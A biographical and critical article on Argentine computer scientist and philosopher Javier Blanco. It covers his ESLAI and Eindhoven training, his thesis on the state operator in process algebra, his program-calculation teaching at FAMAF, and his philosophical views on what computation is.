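# Javier Blanco, computer scientist and philosopher of computing at the National University of Córdoba

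## Who is Javier Blanco, and what posts has he held?

Javier Oscar Blanco is an Argentine computer scientist and philosopher of computing, and a full professor at the Faculty of Mathematics, Astronomy, Physics and Computing (FAMAF) of the National University of Córdoba. He earned his doctorate at the Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, with a thesis in theoretical computer science, then joined a computing degree programme in Córdoba that badly needed teachers with doctorates. He has since moved towards philosophy, studying what a computation is and whether "artificial intelligence" is a helpful name for the programs now called that.

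He trained in formal methods, which D'Argenio (1999), in *Algebras and Automata for Timed and Stochastic Systems*, describes as mathematically based languages, techniques and automated tools for specifying a system and verifying that it meets its specification. One of D'Argenio's examples is the gate at a railway crossing. Engineers can test the gate's controller by running it many times, but these runs may miss a failure. With formal methods, they describe mathematically both the system's possible behaviours and the requirement (whenever a train is in the crossing, the gate is down), then check that all the behaviours meet the requirement.

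Philosophy of computing covers questions that such a check doesn't address. The proof is about a text or an abstract model, the gate is a piece of metal, and it isn't obvious what we can learn about the gate from the proof. The reading list for FAMAF's course *Filosofía de la Computación* includes Amnon Eden's *Three Paradigms of Computer Science* (2007), a fair overview of the field. Eden asks whether computer science is a branch of mathematics, a kind of engineering or a natural science, whether people should find out how a program behaves by deduction or by experiment, and what sort of thing a program is.

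### From ESLAI to Eindhoven

Before he went to Europe, Blanco studied at ESLAI (Escuela Superior Latinoamericana de Informática), the Latin American informatics school. The source is *FOMEC 454*, a 2023 history of the FAMAF computing degree by Tiraboschi and Wachenchauzer, who helped set up the degree.

Jorge Aguirre, the former deputy director of ESLAI, told the school's history in SADIO's *Newsletter* (2003), the bulletin of the Argentine society for informatics and operations research. The small school opened in March 1986 in a mansion on the road to La Plata. It took students who had passed two years of a university degree, gave all of them scholarships and taught them for three more years. The University of Luján awarded the degrees. Many of ESLAI's teachers were visitors from Europe. The money stopped arriving after the change of government in 1989, and the school closed permanently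 in the second half of 1990.

ESLAI was a likely place to develop an interest in formal methods. Álvaro Pereira Paz, a graduate who had gone into industry, wrote in the same issue that the curriculum could have given them somewhat less weight and software engineering somewhat more. By Aguirre's count, 54 of the first 59 students had graduated by December 1989, and 25 graduates went abroad for postgraduate study on foreign scholarships, some of them to the Netherlands. Blanco's path fits this pattern, but Tiraboschi and Wachenchauzer describe him only as a former student, and the newsletter does not list graduates. He probably holds ESLAI's degree, the *licenciatura* in informatics, though the title and year of his first degree remain unconfirmed.

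Blanco defended his doctoral thesis, *The state operator in process algebra*, at Eindhoven on 30 January 1996. Academia Europaea gives the date in its list of the doctorates that the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra supervised, with Jos Baeten listed as Blanco's first supervisor. Process algebra uses algebraic expressions to describe systems that act step by step, so that equations can show when two systems behave alike.

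Pedro D’Argenio, who knew Blanco in these years, studied at the University of La Plata and received his doctorate in November 1999 from Twente, also in the Netherlands. In his acknowledgements, he credits Blanco with introducing him to correctness (whether a program does what it should), semantics (what it means in mathematical terms) and formal reasoning. Later, he writes, Blanco was "my bridge over the Atlantic ocean" and introduced him to Dutch research. D’Argenio spent the last three months of 1994 visiting the formal methods group at Eindhoven, where he met Baeten, who afterwards signed a letter of recommendation for his post at Twente. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, but the order of events in D’Argenio’s account suggests that Blanco was passing formal methods on to other Argentines well before he had a doctorate himself.

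### The computing degree at FAMAF

FAMAF began in 1956 as an institute of mathematics, astronomy and physics and became a faculty in November 1983. In 1990 the university had no computing degree, and the faculty's dean, Oscar Cámpoli, was worried about how few students its three subjects attracted. He set up a commission to design a computing degree, and teaching began in 1993 with 21 students. The faculty added "Computing" to its name in 2015 or 2016 (the two histories of the degree differ on the year).

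According to Tiraboschi and Wachenchauzer, the degree had no budget of its own, no adequate library and no proper laboratory. For some time its only equipment was one PC AT and a computer given by a mathematics lecturer. Visiting professors travelled to Córdoba every two weeks to teach the core subjects. The assistants were volunteers from mathematics, astronomy and physics, and the books belonged to the teachers. The plan of studies had three courses of mathematical analysis and two of general physics but little on the foundations of computing, because Córdoba lacked experts who could teach more. The faculty left the official plan unchanged but brought in Wachenchauzer, who had taught at ESLAI, to rework the content of the courses on ESLAI's model.

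Córdoba was not unusual in this. In a survey for the education ministry, Aguirre and Gabriel Baum found that 21 national universities with informatics degrees together had almost 5,000 students and two teachers with doctorates, only one of them full-time.

Drawing on council minutes and interviews, Barsotti's *Sistema científico nacional, IMAF, FAMAF y la aparición de la carrera* (2025) adds an account of the political disagreements over the degree. Part of the faculty wanted, at most, a degree that would train assistants for physicists and mathematicians. Some feared it would bring too many students, and lecturers who did no research. The plan the council passed in 1992 was half computing and half mathematics and physics because nobody could be sure of finding enough computing teachers. Barsotti gives Tiraboschi most of the credit for the design and considers Wachenchauzer's backing decisive.

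Neither history puts Blanco among the founders, which fits the dates, since the council settled the matter almost four years before he defended his thesis. His part begins with the degree's rescue, which FOMEC funded. FOMEC was a national fund for improving universities, part of a reform programme that the World Bank largely financed. It turned down the faculty's first application, in 1995, because the degree still had too much physics and mathematics in it. The faculty changed the plan and applied again, and FOMEC approved project 454 for 656,240 pesos, when a peso was worth a dollar.

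Part of that money went to recruiting people with doctorates. Each recruit received 21,000 pesos, enough to buy a flat in the city, and an appointment as *profesor adjunto*, the lowest of the three professorial ranks. In return, recruits promised to stay for at least two years. Three former ESLAI students accepted: Blanco, Juan Durán, who had a doctorate from Rio de Janeiro, and Daniel Fridlender, who had one from Gothenburg. D'Argenio later took the post that the university had reserved for a fourth recruit, but he did not receive the payment. All four still worked there full-time in 2023.

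Tiraboschi and Wachenchauzer don't give the year in which Blanco arrived, but it was probably in the late 1990s, since the project was due to start in 1997 and ran for four years, with one recruit planned each year. They ran the project themselves, as co-director and director, so their praise of it may be partial. Still, by 2023 the computing section had 31 teachers with doctorates, 17 of them earned at FAMAF, and about 950 students were entering each year. The faculty had offered its own doctorate in computer science since 2006. Barsotti is more critical of the same fund. He thinks it pushed the degree towards quick professional training, above all through a shorter intermediate qualification for analysts. Nobody has tried to separate Blanco's contribution to any of this from that of the others.

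From 2000 he also taught at the National University of Río Cuarto, in the south of the province. This university also had a link to ESLAI, since Aguirre had created its computing degree with Baum's support. In a lecture there, published as Blanco and Ruiz (2024) in *La peligrosa idea de Turing*, he called it his home and mentioned that he was on leave from his post. SADIO named him and an engineer from Motorola as the general coordinators of its 2004 national conference.

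He was later promoted from *adjunto* to *profesor titular*, or full professor. The author's note to Blanco (2024), in *Cognición computacional*, lists him as holding that rank full-time. The public record does not include the date of his promotion.

### The turn to philosophy

Blanco told his Río Cuarto audience in 2024 that he had lately been working more on philosophy and computing, but his philosophical work began years earlier. He was publishing with the philosopher of technology Darío Sandrone by 2013, and an undated La Voz article on streaming platforms, *Los algoritmos del streaming culturales y humanos*, credits him with fifteen years of work on philosophical approaches.

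Blanco's own faculty, FAMAF, teaches the subject in the course Filosofía de la Computación. Besides Eden, the assigned readings include Peter Wegner on research paradigms in computer science, Timothy Colburn on its methodology, and a conference paper by Pío García and Blanco on universal and particular machines and the origins of scientific computing. García leads research on computer simulation and its relation to scientific experiment. He was also Blanco's first co-director in the research programme that has become the main base for Blanco's work in the philosophy of computing.

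That programme, "Technological objects and information", began in 2019 at the Centre for Advanced Studies of the Faculty of Social Sciences, outside FAMAF. Its current plan, Universidad Nacional de Córdoba's *Objetos Tecnológicos e Información*, covers 2023 to 2028. The plan starts from the premise that nobody can describe a technology realistically by its "technical aspects" alone, because its inner workings and its outside conditions depend on each other.

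One direction is a theory of information. The word has a statistical meaning in the work of Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener, an algorithmic one in the line of work from Alan Turing to Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, and a family of meanings related to content. Blanco's group wants a single concept behind all of them and proposes to start from the work of Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology. Another direction concerns how technologies evolve. The group thinks the best guide is how devices work, whatever their makers intended, whereas historians have mostly studied what devices are for. Its example is image recognition developed by the sports network ESPN, whose mechanism was later used for a completely different purpose in combat drones. Drones are a standing topic of the programme, as are the catalogues of services such as Netflix and Spotify and how they shape taste.

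The plan also includes the claim that choosing what limits society should put on large technical systems is an ethical and political matter, because the behaviour of these systems is hard to predict and science can rarely determine the limits.

Blanco's colleagues come mostly from the humanities. Anahí Ré, who works on writing, literature and digital media, has replaced García as co-director. Sandrone coordinates the programme. He has led a study of drones in the province of Córdoba, with Blanco on the team, and co-directs a project that uses the philosophy of technology to study artificial intelligence. Agustín Berti studies video on demand, its platforms and its interfaces. The first version of the plan, Universidad Nacional de Córdoba's *Objetos tecnológicos e información* (2019), already lists all three as members. It also lists Andrés Ilcic, but only as a member of García's simulation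 project, so his link with Blanco looks indirect.

Blanco said in the 2024 lecture that Aldana D'Andrea, from Río Cuarto, was the first person to complete a doctorate in philosophy under him. She worked on his project on algorithms and drones from 2019 to 2021 and is on the team of its successor, "Reflections on technology, algorithms and information", which he is directing at FAMAF from 2023 to 2027. Blanco and Flavia Costa co-supervised a doctoral fellow who studied SIBIOS, Argentina's biometric identification system, and the tension it creates between security and citizenship.

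According to the author's note to *Cognición computacional*, in 2024 Blanco was director of the master's degree in Technology, Politics and Cultures (Maestría en Tecnología, Políticas y Culturas) and alternate director of FAMAF's doctorate in computer science. Three faculties run the master's degree without FAMAF: Social Sciences, Philosophy and Humanities, and Arts.

Blanco's directorship of the research programme is the best documented of his posts for 2026. The university's current plan, which dates from late 2024 at the earliest and runs until 2028, names him as director, and his own project at FAMAF has another year to run. The evidence for his two postgraduate directorships is the 2024 note, and he may have left either post since.

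## What did his doctoral thesis study, and what did he keep from it?

Blanco's thesis, *The state operator in process algebra*, studies what changes when a simple process is given memory. His two supervisors, Baeten and Bergstra, had invented the state operator. Their 1991 paper, *Recursive process definitions with the state operator*, had also settled some of the main questions about its power and is the obvious starting point for his work.

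### Processes as algebra

Process algebra starts from atomic actions, which are single steps such as "take coin" or "print ticket". There are two ways to combine them. The expression x + y is a choice between x and y, and x·y is a sequence, with y starting once x has finished. A constant δ, called deadlock, stands for being stuck with no possible next step. Seven equations fix how these behave:

```
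x + y = y + x                the order of the options doesn't matter
(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)    nor does the way they are grouped
x + x = x                    offering the same option twice adds nothing
(x + y)·z = x·z + y·z        z follows whichever option was taken
(x·y)·z = x·(y·z)            grouping doesn't matter in a sequence either
x + δ = x
δ·x = δ
```

According to the last two, a process never gets stuck while it has another option, and nothing can follow a deadlock.

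School algebra has one more law, x·(y + z) = x·y + x·z, which process algebra leaves out on purpose. The choice comes after x on the left side and before x on the right. One ticket machine takes your coin and then lets you pick a single or a return. Another fixes which ticket you'll get when the coin drops. Both machines can produce the same sequences of actions, but only the first lets you choose after paying. Baeten and Bergstra point out that the extra law would give a·b = a·(b + δ) = a·b + a·δ, so a process that always reaches b would equal one that may get stuck after a.

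### Adding a memory

The state operator λₛ runs a process together with a stored state s. Three equations define it:

```
λₛ(a) = a(s)
λₛ(a·x) = a(s)·λₜ(x), where t = s(a)
λₛ(x + y) = λₛ(x) + λₛ(y)
```

Here a(s) is the action seen from outside when the process tries to do a in state s, and s(a) is the state that follows. The system's designer supplies both as tables. If a(s) is δ, state s blocks the action.

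Take the process X = inc·X + dec·X, which can add one or subtract one forever, in any order. Nothing stops it from subtracting when the count is already zero. Now give it a memory with the states 0, 1 and 2. The action inc raises the state by one and dec lowers it by one, except that the table turns dec into δ at 0 and inc into δ at 2. Starting from 0:

```
λ₀(X) = λ₀(inc·X + dec·X)
      = λ₀(inc·X) + λ₀(dec·X)
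      = inc·λ₁(X) + δ·λ₀(X)
      = inc·λ₁(X)
```

The last line uses the two deadlock equations. The other two states work the same way, and with C₀, C₁ and C₂ as short names for λ₀(X), λ₁(X) and λ₂(X), the result is:

```
C₀ = inc·C₁
C₁ = inc·C₂ + dec·C₀
C₂ = dec·C₁
```

This is a counter that stays between 0 and 2. X itself has no restrictions, so all of them come from the memory. The final equations no longer contain the operator, and the state appears only as the subscript on a name. Every unknown on the right comes after an action, which in the usual models guarantees that the equations have exactly one solution.

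Baeten and Bergstra had practical uses in mind for the operator. It can express "if … then … else" and handle variables that hold data, so it offers a mechanical way to translate ordinary computer programs into process algebra.

### What finitely many equations can describe

A counter that stops at 2 took three equations, and one that stops at 1,000 would take 1,001 of the same kind. It isn't obvious that any finite set of equations could describe a counter with no upper limit. The question of which processes a finite set of equations can describe is called definability. In *Some of My Favourite Results in Classic Process Algebra*, Aceto (2003) treats definability as one measure of how expressive a process language is, and compares it to the classic ranking of formal languages by the simplest machine that recognises them.

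For the unlimited counter, two equations turn out to be enough, with a for adding and b for subtracting:

```
C = a·D·C
D = b + a·D·D
```

Each D represents one subtraction still available. After n additions the process is n copies of D followed by C, so it can subtract n times before returning to C. This requires equations in which one unknown can follow another in a product. If each term may contain at most one unknown, at its end, the equations are "linear" and describe only regular processes, which have finitely many distinct stages. These include the bounded counter but not the unlimited one.

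Baeten and Bergstra asked whether the state operator makes more processes definable. They allowed only finitely many states, because with infinitely many every process becomes definable and the question is trivial.

The operator adds no expressive power for regular processes because, as in the bounded counter, a set of n linear equations run with k states unfolds into at most n·k linear equations without it.

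For other processes it does add something. Baeten and Bergstra's example is an unlimited counter with an extra action d, which can happen at any moment but only once. This is easy to specify with a memory. The equations make d always available, and two added states control whether it can happen. The first permits d and then switches to the second, which blocks it.

Without the memory, no finite set of equations will do. Suppose one did. We can rewrite it so that every stage of the process is a row of unknowns X₁·X₂·…·Xₙ, where only the first can act and each step replaces it with at most two others. Let m be the largest number of subtractions that any single unknown can perform, and start with 3m additions. The process must now be able to subtract 3m times, so X₁ has to finish and X₂ has to take over. If d hasn't happened by then, X₂ must still make it possible. Now suppose X₁ performs d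 first instead. At most two unknowns replace it, and they can perform at most 2m subtractions before the same X₂ takes over, with d still available. So d can happen twice, which contradicts the description. The state operator prevents this by recording that d has happened, which the row of unknowns cannot do.

So far the operator has been applied once, to a finished process. Baeten and Bergstra made it more powerful by using it inside the equations. Their example is a bag, which holds two kinds of item and gives them back in any order. One outer memory can't produce a bag, however many states it has. To show this for k states, they fill the bag and then use up the first k + 1 unknowns in k + 1 ways, each removing a different mix of items. Two of these ways must end in the same state with the same unknowns left, so the same process remains in both cases, although the two bags should have different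 contents.

A single linear equation is enough inside the recursion. Each time an item goes in, the equation wraps the rest of the process in another copy of the operator. That copy permits one removal of that kind of item and then has no further effect. An outermost copy blocks any removal that no inner copy has permitted. Each copy has the same four possible states, but the number of copies can grow without limit, which gives the process unbounded memory.

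Frits Vaandrager, another of Bergstra's doctoral students, used the same method to define a queue, which returns items in the order they arrived. Even the larger algebra that adds parallel composition (two processes running side by side with their steps interleaved) cannot define a queue. But it can define processes with no fixed limit on the number of possible next steps, which the state operator cannot do because it can block options but never add any. Neither algebra therefore contains the other. Baeten and Bergstra left most of the corresponding questions about the larger algebra open.

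### Blanco's own contribution

Blanco's forty-page paper *Definability with the state operator in process algebra* (1995) was on the same subject. It appeared in the proceedings of ACP'94, a meeting on process algebra held in Utrecht in May 1994. The thesis followed less than two years later.

The titles of the two works are the only evidence of what he added. He may well have worked on the problems that Baeten and Bergstra left open, but that is a guess. His theorems don't seem to have become standard references. Aceto's survey cites several undefinability results, including earlier ones by Baeten and Bergstra, but doesn't mention Blanco. The omission is weak evidence about the quality of his theorems, since Aceto warns that the list is partial and follows personal taste.

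Work on the problem continued in *Pushdown Automata and Context-Free Grammars in Bisimulation Semantics*, where Baeten, Carissimo and Luttik (2022) asked whether recursive equations can describe the same processes as machines with finitely many control states and a stack. In classical language theory, where only the sequences of symbols matter, the two match exactly. They stop matching when the moment of choice matters too, as it does with the ticket machines. Even after repairing the sequence operation, Baeten and colleagues found that equations could not describe some of the machines' processes. The equations lacked what they call "state awareness", a signal that passes from one part of a sequence to the next. The counter with its single d fails for a similar reason.

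Blanco continued to work on concurrency after he returned home. He directed the doctoral thesis of his FAMAF colleague Damián Barsotti, *Implementación eficiente de construcciones de alto nivel para la programación concurrente* (2011), on implementing high-level constructs for concurrent programs efficiently. But the clearest continuity with his own thesis is in how he taught beginners to program.

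### Programs by calculation

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who taught at Eindhoven until the 1980s, started a tradition that treats programming as a kind of calculation. The programmer manipulates symbols by explicit rules and should produce both a program and an argument that it is correct. *An Introductory Course on Programming based on Formal Specification and Program Calculation*, by Blanco, Novaira and colleagues, describes a course in this tradition that they had taught for ten years at Córdoba and six at Río Cuarto.

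They objected to the usual way of teaching verification, in which students write a program first and prove it correct afterwards. The examples are so easy that students already know the program works, so the proof looks like an optional extra burden. In Blanco's course, students start with a logical formula that specifies what the program must compute and transform it until it is a program, so the derivation is almost the same text as the proof.

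One of the exercises asks for the smallest sum of any segment of a list of integers, where a segment is a run of neighbouring elements and may be empty. For the list [1, −4, −2, 1, −5, 8, −7] the answer is −10, from the segment [−4, −2, 1, −5]. The specification is:

```
minSum.xs = the minimum of sum.bs
            over all as, bs, cs with xs = as ++ bs ++ cs
```

The sign ++ joins lists, so bs ranges over all the segments of xs. As a program, this would be wasteful because it lists every segment and sums each one.

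A better program comes out by induction on the length of the list. The empty list has only the empty segment, so minSum.[] = 0. In a list with first element x and remainder xs, written x ▷ xs, a segment either begins at the front or lies entirely within xs. The minimum therefore splits in two. The part about segments within xs is the original specification again, applied to a shorter list, so minSum.xs can replace it. Call the other part g, the smallest sum of a segment that begins at the front. Such a segment is either empty, with sum 0, or it consists of x followed by a front segment of xs. Since x is the same in all the non-empty cases, it can move outside the minimum, which leaves x + g.xs. Altogether:

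```
minSum.[]       = 0
minSum.(x ▷ xs) = g.(x ▷ xs) min minSum.xs

g.[]            = 0
g.(x ▷ xs)      = 0 min (x + g.xs)
```

This program still repeats work, because it computes g afresh at every position. The course removes the repetition with a transformation called tupling, in which one function h returns both results as a pair:

```
h.[]       = (0, 0)
h.(x ▷ xs) = ((x + b) min a, 0 min (x + b)), where (a, b) = h.xs
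```

One pass through the list is now enough. Someone who saw only this last version would struggle to say what it computes. Blanco and his colleagues stress that many programs obtained by calculation can only be understood through the steps that led to them. They also hold that confidence in such a program comes from the calculation and can't come from following its execution step by step. That seems too strong for a function as short as h, which a patient reader could trace and test, but it becomes more plausible as programs grow. Blanco's later complaint that learned programs come without a justification relies on the same standard. A derivation still doesn't prove that the specification captures what people wanted.

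The course resembles the thesis in its use of equations. The state operator turns a process with a memory into plain equations that anyone can manipulate. The course begins with functional programs because they have no hidden state, so students can replace equals by equals. Only later does it move to programs with changing variables, by translation. The detailed derivation of the segment program comes from another Eindhoven thesis, by Rob Hoogerwoord, so Eindhoven probably influenced Blanco well beyond process algebra.

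It is less clear how well this worked for students. In 2008, 191 people registered at Córdoba, 39 left before the first examinations, and 43% of the rest passed the course. Blanco and his colleagues had no similar course to compare these figures with, and first-year dropout is high across Argentina's free public universities. They thought that students who learned the method well went on to write clearer programs with fewer bugs. But some students focused too much on the symbols to step back from a calculation. Blanco and his colleagues interviewed three students who had done well, and none explicitly saw the link between proof and derivation that the teachers considered crucial. One of the three did not understand what a "state" was when the course reached variables that change.

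There was little teaching material in Spanish, so Blanco wrote a textbook with Silvina Smith and Damián Barsotti, *Cálculo de programas*, which the university published in 2008. It is listed as basic reading in the syllabus of FAMAF's *Algoritmos y Estructuras de Datos I*, a course that covers the derivation of loops. Colleagues at the faculty also built software for teaching the method. *FUN*, by Acosta, Cherini and colleagues, presents it as a tool for deriving functional programs. The book is still in use, and is first on the reading list in the 2026 syllabus for *Introducción a los Algoritmos*, a compulsory first-semester course in FAMAF's computing degree.

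## What does he think computation is?

Blanco thinks a system computes to the extent that it can take a coded description of some behaviour and produce that behaviour. The code is a program, and whatever turns it into behaviour is an interpreter. He developed this view with colleagues in Córdoba from about 2010 and has revised it several times since.

### Does a stone compute?

The problem he began with is pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system computes. If it is true, we learn nothing about a laptop from hearing that it computes. Blanco, García and Cherini (2011), in *Convergencias y divergencias en la noción de computación*, think the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave perhaps the best version of the argument, as a theorem. Any open physical system with enough states, Putnam argued, implements any finite automaton without input or output. (A finite automaton is a machine with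 finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them.)

The theorem relies entirely on how the physical states are labelled. Suppose the automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A stone lying in the sun is in a slightly different physical state every minute. If we call its states in the first and third minutes "A" and those in the second and fourth "B", the stone has gone through the same sequence. The theorem is weaker for automata with inputs and outputs, but any system with the right relation between input and output still counts as implementing the automaton, whatever happens inside it.

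Blanco and his colleagues respond by asking what a system does with programs. Let P be a set of texts and B a set of behaviours. An interpreter is a function that assigns a behaviour to each text:

```
i : P → B
```

A physical system realises i if, whenever it receives a program p, it produces the behaviour i(p). For a pocket calculator, P contains key sequences such as "12 × 7 =" and B contains the displayed results. A person following a written table of rules with pencil and paper is also an interpreter, as is a computer's processor running machine code.

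This blocks the labelling trick, at least in its simplest form. An interpreter has to produce the right behaviour for every program it might receive, but labels that someone attaches to the stone afterwards describe only one history.

Blanco and his colleagues rank systems instead of dividing them into those that compute and those that don't. A stone and a bucket of water come last because their behaviours are trivial, a calculator is somewhere in between, and a laptop is near the top. Amnon Eden and Raymond Turner had proposed that a programming language must be Turing-complete, which means that it can express every function a step-by-step method can compute. Blanco and his colleagues find this too strict, because it would exclude the languages of proof assistants such as Coq, which allow only programs that always finish.

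The definition also applies to clocks, though they are not among their examples. An alarm clock that you can set to any minute of the day accepts 1,440 "programs", each with its own behaviour, so it ranks above the stone and far below the laptop. In his 2024 lecture at Río Cuarto, Blanco used clocks to illustrate a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. As Blanco and Ruiz report it, von Neumann said that the mechanism of older automata was harder to describe than their behaviour, and that the computer was the first machine for which the opposite was true.

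The ranking comes in two versions. In the weaker one, i does at least as much as another interpreter i′ if it can produce all of the same behaviours. The stronger version requires one program, int, that makes i act as the whole of i′:

```
(i(int))(p′) = i′(p′)    for every program p′ of i′
```

A calculator app on a laptop is such a program. It makes the entire calculator one of the many things the laptop can do, but no similar program would let a calculator act as a laptop.

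Gualtiero Piccinini, the best-known defender of a mechanistic account of computation, instead holds that a system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate items such as strings of digits by a rule. The rule depends on differences between the items, not on what they are made of. A stone has no such function, so it doesn't compute even to the lowest degree. On this account, a system can also compute without a program. For example, a circuit with fixed wiring that adds two numbers computes their sum, though no text determines what it does.

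Blanco could reply that the two numbers are the program. But if every input counts as a program, then anything with inputs and outputs is an interpreter, including a kicked stone, since the kick determines where it lands. The 2011 definition requires "syntactic" inputs, which presumably excludes kicks, but it doesn't specify what makes an input syntactic.

Errors are also a difficulty, because a calculator that always shows 5 for 2 + 2 perfectly realises a different interpreter. To call it broken, we need to know what it should do. Piccinini can appeal to the mechanism's function. Turner, in *Computational Intention*, appeals to people's attitude of treating a specification as having authority over the device. The 2011 paper offers neither, so its ranking works better as a measure of how programmable something is than as an answer to pancomputationalism.

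### What he takes from Turing

In the lecture, Blanco picked out effectiveness, programmability and abstraction as the important features of the notion of computation in Alan Turing's 1936 paper.

A method is effective if someone can carry it out mechanically, by following exact rules. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical method to decide whether any given formula of logic is provable. To show that there is none, Turing had to define "mechanical method". He described a person working along a tape of symbols with a finite table of rules. For each state and each symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The person stops when no rule applies. Blanco (2014) points out in *Pensar y calcular* that the rules respect human limits of perception and memory, since the person sees only one symbol at a time.

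Programmability comes from the universal machine. A table of rules is finite, so we can write it as a string of symbols and put it on another machine's tape. The universal machine reads that string and then behaves as the coded machine would on the rest of the tape. In *PROGRAMS*, Jones (2012) describes the universal machine as a self-interpreter, which Turing invented by treating programs as data. Blanco notes that a person carrying out the universal machine's table might not realise they were following another machine's code.

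Once programs are data, we can ask one program to judge another. The halting problem asks for a program that takes any program p and any data d and determines whether p will eventually stop on d. Turing showed that there is no such program, and the argument is short:

```
Suppose H(p, d) always answers correctly "stops" or "runs forever".
Define D(p):  if H(p, p) answers "stops", run forever
              if H(p, p) answers "runs forever", stop
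Now run D on its own code, D(D).
```

If H answers that D(D) stops, D(D) runs forever, and if H answers that it runs forever, it stops. H is wrong either way.

Blanco concludes that a universal machine is deterministic but unpredictable. We can explain each of its steps mechanically, but we have no method for predicting the result. He and Berti later used this against an objection that Turing attributed to Ada Lovelace, that a computer can only do what we know how to order it to do. A person can order every step without knowing what the result will be.

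He overstated the point in 2014, when he wrote that no method can determine how a universal machine will behave, even for someone who knows the machine and its input perfectly. Turing's theorem rules out only a single method that works for every input. Many particular cases are easy to decide. For example, the segment program from Blanco's course stops on every finite list, because each call works on a shorter list than the last.

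Programs make layers of abstraction possible. A spreadsheet program interprets your formulas, and the processor interprets the spreadsheet program's machine code, so you can write a formula without knowing anything about the processor. Dijkstra observed that programmers have to use a single technology to connect time scales from a microsecond to half an hour of computing, which differ by a factor of about a billion. Blanco thinks this has no precedent among machines.

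In *Lenguajes y arquitecturas*, García and Blanco (2020) use the first two features to reinterpret the history of early computers. Builders of calculating machines took effectiveness to mean speed, autonomy and reliability, and looked for it in the hardware. Programmability meant flexibility, as with the punched cards of the Jacquard loom. Harvard's Mark I, completed in 1943, kept numbers and instructions separate and in different formats so that it could access both at once. Von Neumann's 1945 design for the EDVAC computer gave up some of this speed and treated instructions and numbers alike, which made the machine much more flexible.

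Meanwhile, programmers were making programs run faster by rewriting them. From 1944, Grace Hopper and her colleague Bloch rewrote the Mark I's routines to use fewer machine cycles and cut running times by 36%. García and Blanco think this combination of effectiveness and programmability characterises computing.

The history is persuasive, but the meaning of "effectiveness" changes in the course of it. A method that takes a billion years is effective in Turing's sense. Gurevich (2020), in *Means-fit effectivity*, considers the traditional notion incompatible with engineering for this reason, and proposes defining effectiveness relative to the tools in use, such as a ruler and compass. García and Blanco could use a similar definition to connect their two senses. They do accept, following the logician Robin Gandy, that people and machines have different limits, since a parallel machine can print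 many symbols at once. Villacís (2025), in *Computadora humana e hipercomputabilidad relativista*, likewise separates the thesis about what a person can compute by following rules from the thesis about what a physical system can compute.

Blanco later moved closer to the mechanists on one point. In his 2011 account, a system's internal states didn't matter, only the behaviour it produced for each program. *Los modos de existencia de los objetos computacionales* (Blanco 2024) holds that effectiveness and programmability are not "extensional", meaning that two systems may behave alike in some cases although only one of them is effective or programmable. So how a system produces its behaviour now matters.

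### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent axiomatic system for the arithmetic of whole numbers leaves some truths unproved. He gave every formula a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be read as a statement about formulas. He constructed a formula G that, on the second reading, means that G is unprovable. If the system proved G, G would be false and the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, so G is true.

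The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this refutes the idea that minds are machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. If a machine could do all the mathematics you can do, it would correspond to some formal system with its own G. The machine couldn't prove that G, but you can see that it is true, so you are not that machine. The same argument applies to any other machine.

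In the lecture, Blanco replied that if no program can solve the halting problem, human minds can't solve it systematically either. He also objects to Penrose's next step, looking for something in the brain that digital machines lack, perhaps a quantum process. He writes that even if such processes exist, there is no evidence that intelligence depends on them, and that digital processes are enough to produce an infinite variety of behaviour.

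Lucas and Penrose would answer that the first reply assumes what they deny. Solving a problem "systematically" means solving it by rules, and they agree that machines can follow rules. But they claim that seeing the truth of G isn't a matter of following rules. Their argument also doesn't require people to be able to solve every instance of the halting problem.

A better reply goes back to Putnam. G is true only if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove "if this system is consistent, then G" as well as you can. To get further than the machine, you'd have to know that the system is consistent, and you have no obvious way to know this about a system complicated enough to capture all your mathematical abilities. Lucas answered that anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind must vouch for its consistency, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including 2 + 2 =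 5. Penrose answered that mathematicians rely on methods they can see to be sound, and that their mistakes are slips they can correct. But the argument depends on people being able to recognise the soundness of the particular system that describes them, and neither answer shows that they could. Blanco is probably right to reject the argument, but his brief reply doesn't refute it. For a refutation, he and Berti refer readers to a 1980 book by Judson Webb.

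### Against digital dualism

In *No hay hardware sin software*, Blanco and Berti (2016) criticise the idea that software is mental or abstract and hardware is the body it inhabits. They see this as a new version of Descartes's division between mind and matter.

Blanco and Berti conclude that the identity of a digital object depends on the programs around it. When you copy a photograph from a floppy disk to a memory stick, you say that you have the same photograph twice, even though the physical traces on the two have nothing in common. The physical trace therefore can't be what makes it the same photograph. The sequence of bits isn't enough either, because one program may treat those bits as text and another as instructions. An encrypted file, for example, is only noise to someone without the key.

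Blanco says the same of data in general. Something is data because a program or a person takes it as data. A file of Python code is data for a text editor and a program for the Python interpreter. "Data", like "neighbour", therefore describes a relation rather than a kind of thing.

Blanco and Berti extend this to hardware. Pong, a video game from the 1970s, once needed an Atari console, but you can now play it on a phone because a program imitates the console's hardware. Engineers can likewise build some basic operations into circuits or write them as programs, and a programmer may not notice the difference.

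They concede that there must always be a physical inscription somewhere, however many layers down. A dualist could accept nearly all of this. The phone is still a physical object, and when we say that the phone and the console run the same game, we seem to be talking about something abstract that the two devices share. The examples show that the boundary between hardware and software can move, but not that there is no abstract object.

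The paper also raises the question of whether its account is circular. Blanco and Berti define a program as something for which there is an interpreter, and an interpreter as something that can mechanically generate behaviours from their encodings. Two terms can be defined together if something else explains both, as the exchange of goods for money explains "buyer" and "seller". Here the explanation relies on "encoding" and "mechanically", which may already presuppose the idea of computing.

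The 2011 definition avoids the circularity, since it mentions only texts, behaviours and a function between them. But it is too broad, and would even allow functions that no Turing machine can compute. Blanco can exclude these by requiring the function to be effective. Turing explained effectiveness by describing a person working with a pencil, without presupposing computers. This explains "mechanically", but the account then depends mostly on Turing's analysis, and less on the notion of an interpreter than Blanco suggests.

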